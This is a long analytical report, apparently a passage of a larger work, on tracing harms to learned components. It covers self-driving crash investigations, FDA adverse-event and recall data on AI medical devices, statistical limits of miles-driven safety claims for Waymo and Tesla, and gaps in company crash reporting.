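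The verdict for Philadelphia is therefore a functional insufficiency with an inattentive supervisor. The logs record an error by a learned component. That error probably helped cause the crash, but this conclusion depends on an assumption about what was visible two seconds before impact. A learned component may have contributed to the San Antonio crash too, but even the component error is a guess there.

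### Is it misleading to single out one component?

The perception system made mistakes in all three cases, but the verdicts differ because the mistakes had different effects. Many safety engineers would object to asking whether one component caused a crash. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents arise from poorly controlled interactions across a whole system, including its managers and regulators, and that looking for the part that failed hides these interactions. The Tempe crash supports her argument. Steadier labels, a preserved tracking history, Volvo's automatic braking or an attentive operator might each have saved Herzberg, so calling the classifier "the cause" is almost arbitrary. It can also suit a company, because a faulty network is less embarrassing than managers who didn't check whether operators were watching the road.

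The objection is right about blame and is a good reason to keep the fourth step, but a component-level answer is still needed because somebody has to decide what to change after a crash, and in which vehicles. Hiring more attentive operators would not have stopped Uber's software from losing track of people, and if Uber had only retrained the classifier, the tracking rule could have failed again the next time an object's label changed. Retraining a network requires new data and new tests, whereas changing a rule may take an afternoon, followed by a long period of checking. A recall also has to cover every vehicle with the same fault, and identifying those vehicles requires knowing which versions contain it. The component-level answer can include several parts, as it should for the Tempe crash.

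### What a company can find out with all the data

Companies can have trouble finding the cause even with recordings and code that outsiders lack. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tested an automated method on incidents involving Volvo Autonomous Solutions' driverless mining trucks. Investigations there often begin with a brief note that, for example, a truck stopped unexpectedly. The time on the note can be several minutes off, and the recording runs to gigabytes.

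Their method gives several AI agents the same summary of the recording, and each looks for causes with a different technique. If the person who reported the incident suggested a cause, only one agent receives it, so the suggestion doesn't steer the others. The researchers tested the method on 12 incidents that engineers had already solved, using the code as it stood before each fix. In 10 of the 12, one of the method's top three explanations pointed to a file that the engineers later changed.

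The reporter's theory about an incident can mislead. In one case, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs drove onto the edge. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded its limit, the search switched off and the truck no longer detected the drop. The reporter had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. A single agent working alone followed that theory and missed the cause. The full method found it, but ranked it third.

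Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers from the driving-software team, who knew the actual fixes, judged the explanations. One accepted at least one explanation in nine cases, the other in four. Seegers and colleagues also cite earlier research on robotics bugs, which found that failures often spread across several components even when the fix is in a single file. This supports Leveson's account of how accidents develop and shows why engineers still look for the one place to make a change.

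The study covers only 12 incidents, all from one company that had already solved them, so it can't show how many incidents companies fail to solve. The method also looks for defects in code, such as geometry errors and badly handled changes of state, and the researchers scored it by the files and functions in each fix. A perception network that misses a stopped car may have no faulty line of code. Its engineers would have to show that the output was wrong, work out which training data would correct it, and replay the incident with the retrained network. A company that announces it has found the root cause may not have done all of that, and may only have found something it could change.

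## Reading failure reports on medical devices

Medicine is a useful comparison because hospitals already use many devices with learned components, so lack of deployment can't explain gaps in the record of failures. US law also requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. If wide use and mandatory reporting were enough to reveal how learned components fail, we could learn it from these reports.

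### 1,614 devices, most of them probably advisory

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the 4 September 2026 update, 76 percent of them in radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and notes that none of the devices uses generative AI.

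The FDA's list of authorised AI medical devices is incomplete. The agency compiles it by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms, according to Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The list also counts authorisations, so it doesn't show how many hospitals use a device, or whether any do.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the devices that only advise a clinician. In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,016 authorisations by what the AI does and found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use. Since radiologists normally read the scans as well, most of the devices are probably advisory on the scale used for vehicles and robots. Exceptions include AEYE-DS, which autonomously diagnoses eye disease from retinal images.

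### How a report reaches the FDA

When a hospital tells a manufacturer that a heart monitor missed a dangerous rhythm, the manufacturer has to decide whether it must report the event. It must do so if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Importers and hospitals have their own reporting duties, while individual clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

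The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It received reports of over 2 million events in 2021, according to *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving ML-Enabled Medical Devices* (Wang, Lyell and colleagues, 2023).

A report classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, gives codes for the type of problem, and includes a narrative. The codes don't separate a model error from other causes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an international version of these codes, in which "computer software" covers both written programs and AI systems. A bug in a monitor's display and a misclassification by its neural network could therefore get the same code. Another code covers unexpected output, which could come from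 the network or from a loose electrode.

Some model errors aren't visible in any single case. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that predicts an 80 percent chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may still be sound, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives an 80 percent chance to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong. Detecting this requires results for the whole group, and MAUDE collects reports one event at a time.

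### What researchers found in the reports

Wang, Lyell and their colleagues also classified reports by hand. They started with 508 devices that earlier reviews described as using machine learning, searched MAUDE for reports from January 2015 to October 2021, and kept only reports on devices whose approval documents or marketing confirmed the use of machine learning. This left 266 reports on 25 devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of them, so most of the accounts came from companies with an interest in how the events were explained.

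One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Many were about mechanical faults, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command. Problems with acquiring data, including these faults, accounted for 82 percent of all reports. The researchers attributed only 25 reports, or 9 percent, to an algorithm producing a wrong result.

Even those 25 can't all be attributed to learned components. In one, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries missed a serious narrowing. The software uses a trained network to trace the arteries in a CT scan, then a physics model to calculate the flow, and the report doesn't establish which part was wrong.

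Problems with how people used the devices were rare but more often harmful. Ten of the 18 reports in this group (56 percent) involved harm to a patient, compared with 13 percent of the reports about device problems. In five cases, people having a heart attack used a home electrocardiogram device that showed a normal heart rhythm. The device detects irregular rhythms but can't detect heart attacks, so its output may have been correct each time. The manufacturer called these user errors, but they also resemble a functional insufficiency, because it is foreseeable that people with chest pain will use a heart device.

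In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports to assess whether AI had contributed to the reported problems. They judged 108 to be potentially related to AI. Another 148, about a third of the total, didn't contain enough information to tell.

Babic and colleagues studied a larger set, 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI-enabled devices. About 63 percent concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app. The paper's table groups reports by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, and the four largest codes hold 776 reports, or 82 percent. This contradicts the paper's claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports. A few products still account for most of the reports, but as with Tesla's crash reports,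 a high count doesn't show that they are the most dangerous.

The reports often lack basic facts. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 73 percent don't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32 percent have no date. The categories can also mislead. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, but neither account linked the death to the device. Another report, classified as an injury, described a false negative from HeartFlow's blood-flow analysis. The company investigated and attributed it to an analyst's mistake, not to the software.

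The totals depend heavily on which devices researchers include and how they match them to reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 adverse events, involving only 36 of the roughly 690 devices it examined. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115, or about 8 percent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Such a mention does not show that a trained model failed.

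Mandatory reporting in medicine has therefore produced many reports, but few of the failures have been attributed to a cause. Deploying more learned components will increase the number of reports, but they won't explain the failures unless they include the evidence needed to trace them.

### Early recalls and missing clinical tests

Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't require a trial on patients. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether devices without reported clinical validation were recalled more often. They checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database and found that 60 had been recalled, in 182 recall events. They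 counted a recall once for each device it covered, so there were fewer than 182 distinct faults.

Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This may be partly because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared a year ago can't yet have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the short follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

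Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. But companies with more customers have more chances to discover a fault, and the analysis didn't adjust for the number of units in use. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

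The study by Ren and colleagues, published in June 2026, found a similar pattern but with more uncertainty. Of its 903 devices, 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6 percent for devices with one, and 7.2 percent for devices whose public documents didn't make clear whether there had been one. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that this last group had a 39 percent higher hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time) than devices with a study. The 95 percent interval ran from 16 percent lower to 252 percent higher, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

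The clearest result was that products combining software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, against 2.1 percent for stand-alone software. The difference remained large after adjustment. Some of these recalls presumably concern the physical parts, and neither study shows how many were due to a learned component. Lee and colleagues put 109 of their 182 recalls under "diagnostic or measurement errors", but a badly calibrated sensor can cause such an error as easily as a badly trained model.

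### One stroke after sinus surgery

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it would add machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Before the change, the FDA had received eight reports about the device in roughly three years on the market. Reuters found that the FDA had received at least 100 since then, and that at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

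This increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations in each period, and the second period is longer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries.

One of the reported injuries is also the subject of a lawsuit, so more is known about it than about most events in MAUDE. In June 2022 a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, used TruDi while inflating a small balloon to widen Erin Ralph's sinus opening. Ralph had a stroke, and surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that a carotid artery was injured, and that the injury led to a blood clot. Her lawyer told the judge that, according to the surgeon's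 records, he had no idea he was near the artery. A court order keeps the records from the public. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system.

According to Acclarent, the learned software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Showing the instrument's position is a separate task, which a navigation system normally does by tracking the instrument and aligning its position with a scan taken before the operation. There are therefore several possible reasons why a surgeon could end up near an artery without knowing it.

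| Possible cause | What would have happened | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | The software mislabelled the anatomy or drew an unsafe path | The saved labels and path, compared with the scan |
| Tracking or alignment | The screen showed the instrument in the wrong place | Tracking logs and the alignment check |
| Instrument | A bent or badly calibrated tip was not where the system assumed | The instrument and its calibration record |
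| Use | The display was right, but the surgeon misread it or didn't rely on it | Video of the operation and the surgeon's testimony |

A later recall shows that the second and third causes are realistic. The California Department of Public Health's *Acclarent Recalls TruDi Navigation System* describes a mismatch between the real and displayed tip positions of certain curettes (scraping instruments) when used with the affected software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), which appears to cover the same problem, lists it under a clearance whose number dates from 2019, two years before Acclarent announced the AI. The recall doesn't explain Ralph's injury, since her surgeon was using a balloon, but it shows that TruDi could display a wrong position for reasons that may have been unrelated to machine learning.

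The learned component's role counts as merely possible under the standard applied to the vehicle crashes, because none of its outputs from the operation are public. The case also appears in the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms, but that entry isn't independent confirmation because the only report it lists is the Reuters article.

Even a report that blames the AI directly may be hard to use. One report to the FDA claimed that the algorithm in Sonio Detect, which helps analyse prenatal ultrasounds, mislabelled fetal structures. That would be a component error, but the report doesn't say that any patient was harmed, and Samsung Medison, the manufacturer's parent company, said the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

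At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain each one fully. As with the vehicle crashes, the company has the recordings that could show how many events its device missed.

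### When nobody notices the failure

A tumour missed by software is harder to notice than a car crash, because the result looks the same as a healthy patient's. A clinician also makes a decision before that result can cause harm. If the radiologist spots the tumour anyway, the patient is unharmed and there is usually nothing to report. If the radiologist misses it too, the patient may not find out for months, and by then the doctors may assume that the tumour is new. A robotaxi company can compare its car's recording with what happened seconds later, but the maker of diagnostic software may never learn what the patient had.

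Suppose, with invented numbers, that software reads the scans of 1,000 people with cancer and misses the cancer in 100 of them. Radiologists find 80 of those 100 cancers, and the other 20 people are told that their scans are clear. For one of these 20 misses to appear in MAUDE, somebody has to recheck the old scan, see that the tumour was visible, and know that software had read it. They also have to regard the miss as a malfunction, even though a product that finds 90 percent of cancers is expected to miss some. More than 20 people could be wrongly told that their scans are clear if radiologists look less carefully after the software finds nothing.

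Clinicians may also fail to report errors they do notice. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of such reports, lists several reasons, including not knowing how to report and a common culture of not reporting. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it, which leaves no record.

In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health lists 244 stand-alone AI devices in categories for which it found no adverse-event reports or recalls. It considers whether nobody uses the devices, they are perfectly safe, or nobody reports their errors. It favours the last explanation, mainly because radiologists readily describe AI mistakes when asked. The count of zero isn't quite right, since Babic and colleagues' table includes two reports in one of these categories, software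 that flags urgent scans. But two reports are still implausibly few for a category with 83 authorised devices, because even software that is 95 percent accurate is wrong on one scan in twenty.

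## Working out what miles driven can show

Two reports about a diagnostic product mean little without a count of the scans it has read. Robotaxis are easier to judge because miles driven are a natural measure of exposure and two companies publish theirs. Waymo counted 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and Tesla counted 3.11 million up to 18 October. Rarer harms take more miles to measure, so a few million miles can provide useful evidence about minor injuries, while hundreds of millions still provide little about deaths.

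### What a record of zero can prove

Suppose a fleet has injury crashes at a constant average rate of r per mile, and one crash doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability that it drives n miles without an injury crash is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.0, so the highest rate compatible with the record is about 3/n.

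For Tesla, 3 divided by 3.11 million miles is 0.96 per million miles. At 95 percent confidence, a record of no injuries over that distance rules out injury rates above 0.96 per million miles, but not lower ones.

Waymo's published benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla drove about two-thirds of its miles, is an estimated 3.25 crashes per million miles in which anyone is hurt. Tesla's limit is less than a third of that. Tesla's record of zero injuries is much weaker evidence about rarer harms, as the table shows. Tesla's estimates come from its *Robotaxi Safety Report*, as relayed by Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*.

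| Outcome and source of the human estimate | Events expected from human drivers in 3.11 million miles | Chance that a fleet no better than human drivers has none |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo, Austin) | 10.1 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Any injury (Tesla) | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Air bag deployment (Tesla) | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, Austin) | 0.53 | 59 percent |
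| Pedestrian or cyclist struck (Tesla) | 0.52 | 59 percent |

A fleet that hit pedestrians and cyclists as often as human drivers would therefore have had a better than even chance of matching Tesla's clean record. Dividing the miles by driving conditions weakens the evidence further. Tesla drove 113,000 of these miles in rain, too few to rule out injury crash rates below about 27 per million miles, which is eight times the Austin benchmark.

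### Which crashes and miles Tesla left out

Tesla claimed no injuries, no air bag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck, but it did not claim zero crashes. The headline of *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) nevertheless refers to five million kilometres without a single accident. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which its editors produced with AI, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi reports in NHTSA's ADS file, up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph.

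The mileage covers only trips since 22 January 2026 with no safety employee aboard. This excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law requires a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. It also excludes Cybercab prototypes with steering wheels and test drivers, two of which were in injury crashes in September. Excluding supervised cars is reasonable in a claim about driverless ones, because the person at the wheel could have prevented or caused a crash. But the prototypes also drive on highways, while Tesla keeps its robotaxi service on slower streets, so the claim provides no evidence about highway driving.

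Tesla also counts injuries more narrowly than the human benchmark. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla counts them only in collisions where the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded crash, another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. The benchmark would include that crash. It might also include the Dallas pothole incident of September 2026, in which a rider alleged an injury. Tesla may have left it out because a safety monitor was aboard, or because it doesn't consider hitting a pothole a collision.

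Including both crashes wouldn't reverse the result. With one event, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. Two injury crashes in 3.11 million miles would be consistent with a rate as high as 2.0 per million, still below the Austin benchmark of 3.25. There could be other excluded crashes, though, and the service's limited hours also weaken the comparison. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that in September the service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., missing late-night hours, when human crash rates are generally higher. A company also chooses when to publish, and it has more reason to do so while its count is zero. Tesla's driverless cars probably have fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on similar streets, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

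A poorly matched comparison can also make a fleet look too dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. That count included cars backing into objects at 1 or 2 mph, collisions that human drivers seldom report. Comparing crashed vehicles with crashes causes a similar error. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make a fleet with an average crash rate look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

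### 275 million miles without a death

The same formula gives the distance needed to test a claim about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

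Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent takes much longer. A fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish a car's safety before release by test driving alone. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but mostly while carrying paying passengers, so those miles couldn't have justified the original release.

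### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, had made a more general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, as in aviation. By the 3/n formula, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure. One computer would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand computers would need about 342 years.

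They also examined two ways to shorten the test. One is to extrapolate from the falling rate at which engineers find bugs, but they found this still takes far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, which is also infeasible to show by testing at such low failure rates. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

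Bayesian methods are a partial solution. They assign probabilities to different failure rates based on evidence such as design analysis and earlier tests, then update them using the miles driven. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues apply a cautious version to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The assessor states only a limited prior belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with it.

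Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 percent chance that the car's rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10 percent chance that it is just above the human rate. The odds that the car has the lower rate therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds, because a car with the higher rate would be less likely to complete it. About 76 million miles without a death are enough, compared with 275 million without the prior belief.

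If the assessor starts out only 50 percent confident, the car needs about 300 million miles and the saving disappears. An assessor who starts at 95 percent needs no miles. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the prior belief, which someone has to justify with evidence other than the miles. That evidence also has to apply to the version being released and to the places where it will drive. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, almost all the confidence would have to come from the prior belief, so Butler and Finelli's conclusion about testing still holds.

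### Waymo's injury record

Waymo has driven enough miles to measure injury crashes directly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies led by Waymo researcher Kusano. The first, covering 7.1 million driverless miles, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human benchmarks. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found 79 percent fewer, according to Claims Journal (2026).

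The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison included only people driving recent models, which have better safety features.

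*Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reported Waymo's latest data in September, which cover all 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
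| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation using the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, about 183, 80 and 3. They cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact, which it isn't. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is sensible because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. The mileage data don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day.

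Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. This probably explains part of the reduction, but not most of it, because the count includes people in other vehicles and on the street. Air bag deployments in any vehicle, which depend much less on whether the Waymo is occupied, also fell by 82 percent. Rear-end collisions fell less than most other types. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, against 169 expected from human drivers.

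Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote these studies, and the company chose the methods. But the two Kusano papers appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of crashes that outsiders can match to NHTSA's reports.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard. Driverless Waymos were in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

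Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. Chance variation in a count of 64 crashes puts the reduction between roughly 60 and 76 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

The results varied by city. The rate of reportable crashes was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain, since Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures measure different outcomes, so both could be right. Differences in local police reporting and in how each study built its human benchmark may also contribute to the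 gap.

The IIHS researchers made their own judgments but relied on Waymo's crash narratives and on mileage the company volunteered. Because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, they couldn't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox. They also said that reading narratives by hand would be unsustainable as fleets grow.

The results don't extend to freeways, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The average human driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo has compared its system with an attentive, sober driver in other research, but nobody records how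 many miles such people drive, so the company can't calculate a comparable crash rate for them.

Even with these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than ordinary drivers on city streets. Company and independent analyses have both found this, and the difference is too large for any one known bias to explain.

### Why the question about deaths is still open

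At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles of human driving. Waymo's record includes about three crashes with a serious injury or death, at least one of which was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's data count crashes regardless of fault.

One to three fatal crashes would be compatible with a fatality rate far below the human rate, equal to it, or somewhat above it. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. To rule out the human rate, it would need about 435 million miles with one fatal crash or about 711 million with three, provided no more occurred. Its four older cities added about 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, reaching those totals would take between 1 and 2.5 years.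 Even then, the comparison would be rough, because Kalra and Paddock's rate counts deaths on all US roads, while Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes on city streets.

Waymo's fleet has caused so few serious injuries that it probably kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Speeding and drunk driving cause many deaths, and Waymo's software avoids both by design. But deaths could come from situations the current record hardly covers, such as freeway driving or a software fault that affects many cars at once.

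### New software, old miles

All these calculations treat the miles as a test of one system, but companies change the system with every release, and its crash rate may change too. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and argues that dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's record so far, but it can't show that the newest release is as safe as earlier ones were on average.

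If a release covers 22 million miles in six weeks of use without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes is 0.14 per million miles, below the human benchmark of 0.21. But that limit is more than ten times Waymo's pooled rate, so the release could be much worse than earlier ones without the serious-injury data showing it. Counting crashes with any injury would reveal a large deterioration sooner, because they are more common, but would still miss a defect like the school-bus one, which Waymo also traced to a new release.

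Tesla's record has the same limitation. About two-thirds of its 3.11 million miles date from after 3 September 2026, so Tesla has little history with any one version. Teslarati reports that the next major version, v15, will have roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier ones. Miles driven with the older software will be evidence about v15 only if Tesla can show that the change didn't make the driving worse.

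### Errors that never become crashes

Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that crash statistics miss problems such as robotaxis blocking bike lanes and obstructing emergency responders. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A car that delays an ambulance can contribute to a death without crashing, and crash rates won't include that delay.

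Crash rates are also weak evidence of how often learned components make mistakes. The rate of injury crashes caused by these mistakes is the mistake rate multiplied by the share of mistakes that injure someone. Suppose a perception network makes 1,000 serious mistakes per million miles. Even if every Waymo injury crash came from such a mistake, a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would mean that only about one mistake in 1,500 injured anyone. A network that made a tenth as many mistakes would have the same crash rate if one in 150 injured someone.

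If the company removes a sensor that was catching mistakes, or moves the cars to faster and busier roads where other drivers have less time to brake, a larger share of the same mistakes can end in a crash. The old crash rate does not show how many mistakes the cars make.

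## Weighing limited deployment against limited disclosure

Public records name very few cases in which a learned component's mistake caused harm. There may be few systems in service, or they may seldom fail in ways that hurt anyone. Failures may also go unrecorded or not be traced to a component, or companies may know about them and not publish them. For cars, limited deployment is no longer a good explanation. Untraced causes explain much of why so few cases are named, and many crashes involving Level 2 cars are also never reported to the people responsible for counting them.

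### What each explanation predicts

If few systems are in service, reports of every kind, even of scraped bumpers, should be scarce and should increase roughly in step with the fleet. If harmful failures are rare, a large fleet should produce many minor reports and few serious ones, and data the company doesn't control, such as insurers' records, should show the same pattern. If failures go unrecorded or untraced, closer investigation of the same fleet should find crashes or causes missing from routine reports. If companies know more than they publish, the details should emerge when a court or regulator forces them to answer. More than one explanation can be true of the same fleet, so the aim is to judge which matters most in each sector.

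Waymo has reported many crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* counts 648 in NHTSA's file between June 2025 and April 2026 with Waymo's system engaged, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. That is about two crashes a day, or 5.6 per million miles. The rate of injury crashes is only 0.67 per million miles, which is consistent with a large fleet that has few harmful failures. The main gap in the record is the causes of the crashes.

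Even manufacturers do not learn of every crash involving their Level 2 cars. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, but NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that Tesla largely receives these data only when a crash sets off an air bag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Air bags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data, so even severe crashes can go unreported. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's data link had not reported. Most of the other manufacturers it asked rely mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes.

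Reports can also arrive months late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). According to Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi, Tesla had filed some reports several months or more after the crashes, when the rules generally allowed one or five days, and blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 potentially late reports. The sources Tesla gave for these crashes included the NTSB, "Employee Verbal Notification" and "Data Privacy Request". Citing a newspaper article, NHTSA also asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed a drunk driver for that crash. The letter is a request for information and doesn't establish that Tesla broke the rules.

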